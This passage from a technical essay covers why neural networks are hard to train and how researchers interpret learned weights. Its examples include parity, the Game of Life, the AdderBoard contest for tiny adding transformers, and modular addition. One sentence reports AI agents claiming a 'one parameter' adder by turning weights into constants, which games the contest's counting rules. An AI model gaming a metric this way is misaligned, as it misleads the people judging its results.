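Suitable weights may be hard to find even when they exist. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest considered a network with n binary inputs, two hidden threshold units and one threshold output. They proved that deciding whether any weights reproduce every label in a given list of examples is NP-complete. A fast general method for this problem would therefore give fast solutions to the travelling salesman problem and many others for which no fast method is known. The conclusion that training is hard depends on P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that no such method exists.

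Their proof encodes a puzzle as training data. The puzzle is to divide some elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. For elements 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the answer is to separate 2 from the others. In the training data, the strings 100, 010 and 001 stand for the elements and are labeled "no". The strings 110 and 011 stand for the subsets and, like 000, are labeled "yes". If the output unit computes AND, each "no" string must get a 0 from at least one hidden unit, which assigns the string's element to a group. No hidden unit can output 0 for both 100 and 010. It must output 1 for 000, so its bias is not negative. To output 0 for both strings, it would need weights below minus the bias on the first two inputs, and it would then also output 0 for 110, which is labeled "yes". Finding the weights therefore solves the puzzle.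 Six more examples, on three extra inputs, rule out other output functions.

This result concerns fitting deliberately difficult data exactly with a network of fixed size. Blum and Rivest noted that another network or another encoding of the input might make the same data easy to fit. In their example, the network's output unit computes XOR. Training this network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values, but a single threshold unit can fit the same data if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. This unit needs about n² weights instead of 2n, but linear programming can find them quickly.

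Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that no efficient algorithm can learn every threshold circuit of a certain constant depth and moderate size from examples. This holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so using a larger network does not help, and it holds even if the answer only has to be slightly better than guessing. The proof assumes that at least one of three problems is hard: inverting the RSA cipher, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognizing squares in modular arithmetic.

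In a toy version of RSA, the public key is the numbers 33 and 3. Encrypting 4 means raising it to the power 3 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which gives 31. Decrypting 31 means raising it to the power 7, the private key, and taking the remainder again, which gives 4. Anyone with the public key can encrypt as many messages as they like, and so collect unlimited pairs of ciphertext and message. An algorithm that learned to decrypt from these pairs would break the cipher. But a small circuit can decrypt if it has the private key built in, so someone who knows the key can write weights that nobody else can feasibly learn. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* showed under the same assumptions that threshold circuits stay hard to learn even if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels.

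Neither result covers parity, which is easy to learn with the right algorithm. Each example gives one linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, about which bits matter. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, then identifies those bits. For 50 bits, 60 random examples suffice more than 99.9 per cent of the time. (This works only if the labels are correct, and even a little noise in them makes the problem much harder, as far as anyone knows.) The difficulty with parity is specific to gradient descent and similar methods.

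### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained ReLU networks on parities of randomly chosen subsets of n bits. They proved that about 1.5n hidden units can compute any such parity, and they gave the networks 10n. Accuracy fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

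To see why, write each label h(x) as 1 or −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. Let gⱼ(x) be the slope of that output with respect to weight j. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to weight j is

average of p(x)·gⱼ(x) − average of h(x)·gⱼ(x),

with both averages taken over all inputs. The first average is the same whichever parity is the target. The target affects training only through the second, which measures how well h correlates with gⱼ.

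Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so their product averages 0. In geometric terms, they are perpendicular. The 2ⁿ parities act as perpendicular axes of length 1, and the second average is the component of gⱼ along one of them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of all these components add up to no more than the squared length of gⱼ. A typical squared component is therefore at most that squared length divided by the number of axes. Adding up over all the weights gives the theorem:

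variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/|H|

Here |H| is the number of possible targets, and G² is an upper limit on the sum of the squared slopes gⱼ(x)², averaged over inputs.

For n = 50, |H| is 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. The part of the gradient that depends on the target then has a typical size of at most G/2²⁵, about 0.00000003·G. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps 24 binary digits, so rounding errors can be as large as this signal. Sampling is a bigger problem, because training estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, and the estimate varies by chance by around G/√B. Reducing that variation to the size of the signal takes about 2⁵⁰ examples, as many as there are strings. At a million examples a second, one step of gradient descent would take 36 years.

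The bound holds for any architecture, so extra layers or units do not help unless they make G enormous. Learning fails because the slope contains almost no information about where to go, rather than because of the local peaks Minsky expected. If only three of the 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible targets and the bound on the signal rises to G/140, which is large enough to detect.

The theorem describes the gradient at one fixed setting of the weights, so it does not quite prove that training fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) makes this point and gives a counterexample in which gradient descent on small batches learns parities efficiently from carefully designed initial weights, chosen without knowing the target. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain that such constructions turn the network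 into a general computer that carries out Gaussian elimination. The designer has therefore written the learning algorithm into the initial weights as a program.

The argument also needs a target drawn at random from many, so it does not explain why ordinary training fails on the parity of all n bits, where there is only one possible target. Shoshani and Shamir studied any single parity with enough relevant bits. They analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer, random initial weights, a simplified loss and some noise added to each step. They proved that the output stays almost uncorrelated with the target unless the width or the number of steps is exponentially large in the number of relevant bits. The constants are too loose to guarantee anything useful for 50 bits, but the proof explains why training fails. A unit with random weights switches on and off in a pattern that is almost uncorrelated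 with parity. The correlation can be far larger if the unit's weights on the relevant bits are all equal, as in the zigzag network. The gradient is informative near the written solution, but random initial weights are almost never close to it.

### Slow progress on sparse parities

Gradient descent can learn a parity if only a few bits matter. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested 15 network designs, including ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, on strings of n bits (up to 30), of which k (two to four) mattered. For every combination of design, batch size, type of initialization and loss function, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k.

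That is close to the known limit, on the order of nᵏ queries, for methods that learn from noisy averages over examples, as gradient descent does. The limit comes from computation rather than a shortage of information, since about 15 yes-or-no answers could in principle identify which of the 27,405 possible sets of four bits out of 30 is the right one.

Accuracy stays at chance for most of a run, and then the error suddenly drops. Barak and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that training searches at random until it gets lucky. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some would have if they were guessing at random. Runs that shared initial weights but saw different examples also tended to finish at about the same time.

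Instead, the weights on the relevant bits slowly grow larger than the others. The slope for the weight on bit i depends on how well the unit's on-off pattern correlates with the target multiplied by bit i (with bits written as 1 and −1). This product is a parity of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because the multiplication cancels it, and a parity of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. Threshold patterns tend to correlate better with smaller parities, so each step increases the relevant weights slightly more. Measuring the weights can therefore reveal progress well before the accuracy changes. The method has limits, though. For longer strings, the number of steps grew faster than the original trend, and networks with only k hidden units, the minimum, needed batches of at least 16 examples.

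Networks can learn small parities from little data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to compute the parity of three bits in a 20-bit string, and about 2,000 of the roughly one million possible strings were enough for perfect accuracy on new ones. A learning rule that spreads the computation over more of the network raised a measure of participation from 0.15 to 0.96 and left accuracy at 100 per cent. The choice of training rule can therefore decide which of many equivalent sets of weights a reader has to interpret.

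*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) shortened the plateau by modifying the hidden layer's gradient before each step. Its networks typically learned within a few passes through the data. The test cases had two relevant bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50, which gives each between about 80,000 and 230,000 possible targets. The improvement therefore does not extend to parities with many relevant bits.

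### What makes parity easier to learn

Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct solution predicts no better than chance. Changing the training data can make partial solutions useful. Barak and colleagues cite several papers from 2020 to 2022 in which networks learn parities efficiently because the input strings are not uniformly random. Suppose three bits matter and each bit is 1 only a quarter of the time. The label is then 1 in 37.5 per cent of cases when a relevant bit is 0, and in 62.5 per cent when it is 1. An irrelevant bit makes no difference to the label's frequency, so simple counting identifies the relevant ones. If each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, all these figures would be 50 per cent. The gap shrinks as more bits matter, unless 1s are rarer still. With 25 relevant bits it falls from 25 percentage points to 0.000006, but it is about 38 points if each bit is 1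 only one time in 50.

Intermediate answers help even more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a task in which each input was a set of k small images, each showing a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the slopes. Networks trained only on this label made no visible progress for larger k, even after 20,000 steps, but those also given the slope of each line learned the task within 2,500 steps.

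For a string of bits, the natural intermediate answers are running parities: the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) analyses a *curriculum*, or ordered series of training tasks, built from these parities. A learner that has one running parity needs to find only one more bit to get the next. If 25 of 50 bits matter, there are at most 50 candidate bits at each of 25 stages, or 1,250 candidates in total. Without intermediate answers, there are 126 trillion possible sets of 25 bits.

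*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses the same effect on a smaller scale, revealing one step to turn a parity of three bits into a parity of two. Under a conjecture the paper cites, ordinary networks need at least on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ steps to learn a parity of k bits out of n. With 50 input bits, ignoring constants, the hint lowers that minimum from 2,500 steps to 50.

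*Learning through Internalization* (2026) first trains a model to write out k intermediate bits, then removes them one phase at a time so that the model will eventually give the answer directly. The model's architecture also contains a fixed activation function that equals parity on whole numbers, so a person has already written part of the solution. Intermediate labels also provide part of the solution, because whoever supplies the running parities has to know which bits matter. This makes the labels much closer to source code than a list of final answers is.

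### The Game of Life

Parity is an extreme case, so it is worth looking at a rule that nobody designed to be hard to learn. Conway's Game of Life is played on a grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, wrote weights for it by hand. If N is the number of live neighbours and c is the cell's own state, the core of their network is:

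- h₁ = ReLU(N + 0.1·c − 3)
- h₂ = ReLU(N + c − 2)
- y = ReLU(h₂ − 10·h₁)

For a live cell with three live neighbours, h₁ is 0.1 and h₂ is 2, so y is 1. With four live neighbours, h₁ is 1.1 and h₂ is 3, so the last sum is −8 and y is 0. The network applies the same 25 weights at every cell and has no others. Two of them are in a final step that pushes outputs towards 0 or 1. Stacked copies of the network predict several steps ahead.

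Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 networks of this minimal design from random initial weights, each on a million boards. Only three (4.7 per cent) learned the rule. None of the minimal networks for two or more steps succeeded. When the researchers flipped the sign of one initial weight in a network that had succeeded, training failed about 20 per cent of the time. Training on boards where each cell was alive with probability 0.35 raised the success rate to 14 per cent.

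Extra width made a larger difference. With three times as many units, and 85 weights instead of 25, more than half of the networks learned one step. For two steps, it took four times the minimal width to pass 50 per cent, and for three or more steps even 24 times was not enough. Using more weights than a function needs is called *overparameterization*. Springer and Kenyon explain its benefit by the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, the idea that large networks train well because they are likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky initial weights. A calculation fits this idea, though it is rough because it treats pairs of units as independent even when they share a unit. Three independent attempts, each with a 4.7 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success only 13 per cent of the time. But the six first-layer units in the wider network form 15 pairs, and 15 attempts would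 produce at least one success about half the time. Extra width also makes interpretation harder, because the trained network has more weights to read than the one a person would write.

Later results are mixed. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) also used minimal networks, and none of them learned to predict three or more steps. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that a polynomial activation function makes the one-step rule much easier to learn. The next state has to rise and then fall as the number of live neighbours grows. A single polynomial can produce this shape, whereas several ReLU units must be combined to do so.

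### From worst cases to natural tasks

Springer and Kenyon's evidence does not support their suggestion that their findings may extend to classifying images and audio, and to "virtually every other application of machine learning", since tripling the width was enough for one step of Life. Neither do the hardness theorems. A worst-case theorem shows that every efficient method fails on some instances, but not that those instances are common in practice. The data in Blum and Rivest's proof encode a puzzle, and the circuits in Kearns and Valiant's proof contain a secret key.

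In most natural tasks, unlike parity, a small part of the input also gives some information about the label. Ink in the middle of an image is evidence against the digit 0, for example, so even a single pixel is informative, and the gradient depends on the target from the start. Changing one pixel rarely turns one digit into another, unlike in parity, where flipping any relevant bit changes the answer.

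Functions that are hard to learn also occur outside proofs. A task with several hidden steps can resemble parity if the training data contain only the final answer. Computing three steps of Life involves no cipher or disguised puzzle, and people can write the weights by stacking three copies of a small network. Yet most of the trained networks failed to learn the task, even with 24 times the necessary width.

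## Ten-digit addition: written weights and learned weights compared

Addition allows a direct comparison of written and learned weights because it is easy to write as a circuit and, unlike parity on many bits, networks can learn it through ordinary training. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a public contest begun in 2026 to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. A transformer combines MLPs with attention, which retrieves information from earlier positions in a sequence. Attention scores each position by how well its key vector matches the current position's query vector, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the positions' value vectors.

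### The contest

AdderBoard grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could for ten-digit addition. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, or weights, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644.

To qualify, a network must get at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random sums exactly right. It produces the answer one digit at a time and receives each digit back as input before producing the next. The program that runs this loop must contain no steps specific to addition, so that it could perform a different task with different weights.

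One table ranks trained networks, whose weights must come from a general-purpose learning algorithm. The other ranks hand-coded networks, which prove that an architecture can express addition whether or not training would find the weights. Several hand-coded entries list Codex or Claude Code as tools, so the weights were not always worked out by a person, and language models were helping to write them months before the paper that named weight-space programming.

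In April 2026, the hand-coded table listed adders with 10 to 197 parameters, and the trained table listed adders with 62 to 6,080. Both records have since been beaten, or had already been beaten by adders missing from the tables. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters that passes all 10,010 tests, made up of 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a five-parameter adder that an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 had designed from the rules alone, in eight minutes and for $1.05. Ganesan gives the previous record as 10 parameters on a strict count and 6 on a disputed one.

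### A hand-coded adder, step by step

The first job is to bring matching digits together. Arch222, in *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder (<100 params)*, describes a 22-parameter network, written entirely with Codex, that does this through its input format. Both numbers appear with their last digit first, and zeros take the place of the plus and equals signs:

0, ten digits of a, 0, 0, ten digits of b, 0, then the sum

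For each digit of the sum the model predicts, the matching digit of a is 22 tokens before the latest token, and the matching digit of b is 10 before it. The digits of the previous column are 23 and 11 before it. Four attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with separate queries, can each fetch one of these four digits.

An attention head can attend to the token a fixed distance back by rotating each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If the angle is 10° per token, a query rotated by an extra −220° lines up exactly with the key 22 tokens back. If the score is the cosine of the angle between query and key, that key scores 1 and the keys on either side score 0.985. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 widens the gap to about 15. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so each adjacent key gets about a four-millionth of the weight that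 the matching key gets.

The second job is the carry. With round numbers in place of any particular entry's weights, the calculation goes as follows. Let t be the sum of the two digits in the current column, p the sum of the two in the previous column, and s the digit just written. If the previous column produced a carry, p − s is 10 or 9. If it did not, p − s is 0 or −1. The lower value in each case occurs when the previous column had itself received a carry. It follows that

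u = t + (p − s)/10

is either the current column's true total, incoming carry included, or 0.1 less. Two ReLU units, which the contestants call hinges, test whether that total reaches 10:

o = (ReLU(u − 9) − ReLU(u − 9.9)) / 0.9

A true total of 9 or less gives o = 0, and 10 or more gives o = 1. Subtracting 10·o from u leaves a value v within 0.1 of the correct digit. For 57 + 68 the first four steps are:

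| Column | t | p | s | u | o | v | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tens | 11 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

Finally, the network turns v into a digit by giving each digit d the score 2vd − d² and writing the digit with the highest score. This score equals v² − (v − d)², so the digit nearest to v scores highest. For v = 0.9, the digits 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 0.8 and −0.4. Writing 1 removes the error of 0.1 before the next step, much as a clamp does between logic gates. The network needs only one layer because the loop runs it eleven times, once for each column of the answer, whereas the textbook circuit has a separate full adder for every column.

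*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a 36-parameter network that works differently. Its designer made the attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one token to the next, so attention adds the digits at their proper place values and stores the whole sum as a single number. The network then repeatedly finds the largest digit that fits into what remains. This takes at least 11 decimal digits of precision, and 32-bit numbers have only about seven, so the network runs in double precision. The designer wrote it almost without AI help and recalls that Claude Code, when asked to debug it, mostly tried to "correct" things that were odd on purpose. The designer also doubts that training could produce these weights, partly because the very large output scores would make training unstable.

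### What MicroAdder learned

Zarechnev's trained network also starts with the last digits and has two hidden units, but it represents each digit as a point on an arc of a circle. Attention gives the two digits of a column about half the weight each, so it returns the midpoint between their points. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive guide to the version before the 57-parameter one, explains this method.

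The midpoint of two points on a circle lies at their average angle, so its direction depends only on the sum of the two digits. In the 57-parameter version, neighbouring digits are 7.7° apart, so the pairs 3 and 5, 4 and 4, and 2 and 6 all give a midpoint 30.8° past the point for 0. The midpoint is closer to the centre when the digits are further apart, by up to 18 per cent for 0 and 9. The two hidden units then detect whether the sum has reached 10. A model trained with only one hidden unit got about 60 per cent of the digits right.

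Zarechnev's account of how carries travel is less convincing. The network writes the ones digit first, so each written digit is available for the next step, and the hand-coded method above depends on this. Yet he writes in the introduction that the network cannot use those digits and must work out carries by looking ahead at the inputs, as fast hardware adders do. Later he reports that the 57-parameter version does pass carries through its written digits, a method that appeared after he used one matrix of ten numbers in three places. If he is right, two networks from the same project that pass all the same tests handle carries differently, so an explanation of one may be wrong for the other.

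Reading trained weights also helped Zarechnev shrink the network from 242 parameters to 57. At one stage the digits lay on an ellipse, and training made its two axes almost equal (a ratio of 1.005), so he replaced it with a circle, which needed one fewer parameter. In another matrix, one row had shrunk to nearly zero, so he removed it. However, trained weights show only one solution and are weak evidence about which others exist. Two matrices he wanted to merge pointed in somewhat opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.30), which suggested that one matrix could not do both jobs. When he forced them to be the same and trained again, the network still learned to add.

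### Practice with carries

Training on random sums gives a network very few examples of long carries. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. A carry that starts in the ones column and runs through all nine others therefore occurs about once in two billion random sums.

A network can get close to AdderBoard's threshold without handling such cases. Ziming Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* sketches a design that looks at only three columns at a time, weighted 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and estimates its accuracy at 99.5 per cent. That seems to be the accuracy per digit. The error can occur in eight places in a ten-digit sum, so only about 96 per cent of complete sums would be right. The design needs about ten parameters, but Liu found such unequal weights hard to learn.

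Zarechnev changed the training data so that 80 per cent of the examples were at first sums with many carries. For the smaller networks, this share fell steadily between steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier schedule had removed these examples whenever accuracy rose, but accuracy then dropped, the examples came back, and the cycle kept repeating. Under the fixed schedule, accuracy on complete sums stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and then jumped above 90 per cent within a few thousand. Researchers call such a sudden change from memorizing to generalizing *grokking*.

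Zarechnev reports that the new curriculum raised the share of successful seeds (runs from different random initial weights) from about 10 per cent to 100 per cent. About one seed in ten succeeded with 75 parameters under the old curriculum, and three out of three succeeded with 74 under the new one. If the rate were still 10 per cent, three straight successes would happen one time in a thousand, so the curriculum very probably helped. The true rate could still be well below 100 per cent, since even a 50 per cent rate would produce three straight successes one time in eight. For the 57-parameter network, he lists a single successful seed.

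### What the parameter counts measure

The networks in the two tables have different architectures, so the gap in parameter counts can't be attributed to learning alone. Zarechnev does attribute it to learning, and puts the overhead at 1.43 times by comparing his 57 parameters with hand-coded designs of 36 to 40. The ratio would be 5.7 against the ten-parameter leader and 11 against Ganesan's five-parameter design. A cleaner test would train the hand-coded architecture itself from random weights, as Springer and Kenyon did for the Game of Life.

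The counts also depend heavily on the rules. AdderBoard counts a number once however many times the network reuses it, and does not count fixed position codes. MicroAdder uses one matrix in three roles, so under these rules the matrix counts as ten parameters instead of thirty, and the constants that place the ten digit positions on a spiral are not counted. The designer of the 36-parameter adder calls the count a matter of opinion and gives 95, 36 and 28 as possible counts for much the same network. In the code file *TinyAdder*, the designer gets down to nine and admits to pushing the rules. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest with a stricter count that includes frozen numbers and most stored constants. The loosest count came from Ganesan's agents, which reached "one parameter" in the session after the five-parameter result by turning four weights into constants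 in the Python code.

The other hand-coded networks in the table use milder versions of that trick. Five numbers are enough only because the architecture already contains most of the method: which weights are equal, which are zero, and how the position code repeats. AdderBoard bans addition-specific code in the loop that runs the network, but designers can still build addition into the network's structure. A network with ten free weights arranged for addition can compute little else, whereas a general MLP with a few hundred can compute many different functions. The smaller network's weights are therefore closer to a machine's settings than to a program.

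The trained entries have help of this kind too. Zarechnev chose the arc of digits, reversed the numbers, and copied a rotation from a 40-parameter hand-coded design. The rotation lets attention distinguish one direction from the other. He also gave digits of equal place value the same position code, so the design already marked which digits belong together before training set the 57 learned numbers. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) had proposed sharing codes this way for larger transformers, which often fail on numbers longer than those in their training data.

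### Binary addition without logic gates

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Casey Primozic gave a network much less help. Primozic trained an MLP to add two 8-bit numbers, with results above 255 wrapping round to 0. The network received 16 separate bits, without attention, a loop or information about which bits had the same place value. Primozic expected it to learn something like a chain of full adders, and thought it might need eight layers to pass a carry from one end to the other. Three layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, with 422 parameters in total, were enough.

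The weights were unreadable at first, but many were close to round numbers such as 0.5 and −0.25. Primozic repeatedly rounded those and let training continue until a pattern emerged. In many first-layer units, the weights doubled from one bit to the next, and bits in the same position in the two numbers had matching weights. Such a unit converts both numbers from binary and adds them in one step. With weights 4, 2 and 1, for example, the bits 101 and 011 give 5 + 3 = 8. Digital-to-analogue converters, the circuits that turn stored audio into a voltage, work the same way.

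The network then had to turn the total back into bits. As the total counts upwards, its lowest bit goes 0, 1, 0, 1, the next goes 0, 0, 1, 1, and each higher bit alternates half as fast as the one below it. The first layer's activation function produced smooth waves with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. The later layers combined these waves and flattened them towards −1 and 1, Primozic's codes for the bits 0 and 1. The network did not need to pass carries from bit to bit, because the weighted sum already included them. The hand-written parity network also computes a sum and then applies a function that goes up and down.

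Someone who looked for AND and XOR gates in these weights would have missed the network's method, which is analogue addition. The 36-parameter adder, which a person designed, also adds this way, holding its whole sum in one number. Primozic's description of the trained network is incomplete. For some output bits, the network built the wave it needed by adding waves of other periods, and Primozic could not tell whether this followed a general rule or was a coincidence.

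The activation function probably also mattered. Primozic had designed it so that a single unit could compute XOR, and its graph looks like one period of a flattened sine wave. When Primozic replaced it with an ordinary sine, training produced much the same solution, with weights that were fractions of π. Both functions rise and fall, while a single ReLU cannot do both. But waves also appear in ReLU networks trained on addition modulo a prime, and researchers have worked out the formula there in much more detail.

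## Modular addition: a trained network turned back into a formula

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Hours on a clock add this way with p = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Working out what a trained network does is much harder than writing weights for the task by hand, which takes little skill because there are only p² pairs of numbers and a network can have one hidden unit for each.

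Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives each number as a list of 113 inputs, all 0 except the one standing for that number, which is 1. It passes these through four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 ReLU units, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorized those pairs but got most of the others wrong until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it suddenly generalized.

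### Adding by rotating

The researchers found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is a *frequency*, the number of times the points go round the circle as a counts from 0 to p. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using school trigonometry:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
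- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c.

For a small example, let p = 7 and k = 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. That is correct, since 5 + 4 = 9 = 7 + 2. The network needs no separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn returns to the same point. The scores are:

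| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. All five waves peak together only at the right answer. If they count equally, that answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

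### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

A *Fourier transform* rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the weights that encode the input numbers and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong. Later layers used five of these. The weights from the hidden units to the scores form a 113-by-512 table. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this table with an error below 0.55 per cent of its overall size.

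The trigonometric identities also appeared in the hidden layer. For frequency 14, the combination of hidden units that should equal a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) was mostly 44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb). The two coefficients are nearly equal and opposite, as the identity requires. A pure cos(w(a + b)) explained 93 per cent of that combination's variation.

To test whether the network uses the regular pattern or only produces it as a by-product, the researchers removed or replaced parts of the computation, a method called *ablation*. Without the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else from the final scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Replacing the outputs of 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas that each used a single frequency raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. The initial loss was only about 0.0000002, so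 these percentage changes matter less than the fact that so much of the network was dispensable.

Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to follow training. They measured how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and this performance began to improve thousands of steps before accuracy on new pairs did. As with sparse parities, the sudden jump in accuracy followed gradual changes in the weights. The network developed the circular method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, then removed the memorized answers.

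### From a formula to weights

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked in the opposite direction and wrote down a formula for the weights. His network is a two-layer MLP without attention or biases, whose hidden units square their weighted sums. Each hidden unit has one frequency and two phases, φ₁ and φ₂, which are random shifts of its waves. Its weights are:

- cos(wa + φ₁) from the input for a
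- cos(wb + φ₂) from the input for b
- cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) to the output for c

Squaring the sum of the two input waves produces their product, which contains cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplying this by the output weight gives half of cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the phases have cancelled, plus other waves that still contain random phases. Over many hidden units, the waves without phases add up and the others largely cancel, more completely as the number of units grows.

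Gromov then compared these weights with trained ones, which were also waves. The phase of a trained unit's output weights was usually close to the sum of its two input phases. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer hidden units than the formula needed, because training could find phases that cancelled better than random ones. A later paper by Yip and colleagues objects that Gromov showed only that the weights were roughly single waves, not that the network uses his formula. The match between the phases is further evidence that it does, but he did not test the formula by ablation.

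The same weights work with ReLU units if the network is wide enough, though Gromov had no proof of this. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports over 99.8 per cent accuracy for networks built this way with 512 hidden units. With ReLU, input weights shaped like square waves did better than smooth cosines, which may be why training ReLU networks tends to produce square waves.

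A formula for weights is easy to edit, like source code. To compute a² + b² instead of a + b, Gromov replaced a and b with their squares in the input weights and left the output weights alone. For (a + b)², he put a modular square root into the output weights, but accuracy was only about 50 per cent because a number that has a square root modulo p usually has two, and the formula can use only one. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the approach to sums of more than two numbers. The formula also works for any p. By contrast, Li and colleagues trained a network to output the weights for a chosen prime, and it was nearly perfect on primes from its training data but only partly successful on new ones.

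### The clock and the pizza

A different network may add by a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They called the method described by Nanda and colleagues the "Clock". It multiplies values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention can do. In one version they fixed the attention to average the two inputs, which makes the network equivalent to a ReLU MLP. This network used another method, which they called the "Pizza".

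Like the small trained adder MicroAdder, the Pizza method starts with the midpoint of the two numbers' points on the circle, which lies at their average angle. In the example with p = 7, the midpoint for 5 and 4 is at 231.4° and the midpoint for 0 and 2 is at 51.4°, on the opposite side, although both pairs should give 2. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions as the same. Doubling the angle does this, and the network can approximate it with two absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units can compute each absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

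The method has a weak spot. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other, their midpoint is near the centre and its direction is hard to detect. The midpoint for 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but for 1 and 4 the distance is only 0.22. The score for each answer is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)),

where the first factor is that distance. Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the fixed-attention network's input representation to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75 per cent. One circle alone gave the right answer for only 33 per cent of pairs and three circles for 91 per cent, so different circles cover for each other's weak spots.

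Networks with strong attention tended to use the Clock, while those with weak attention and wide layers tended to use the Pizza. Many networks used neither. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that one abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. Even if that is right, the distinction between Clock and Pizza helps predict which pairs of numbers a particular network will have difficulty adding.

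### Testing an interpretation by proof

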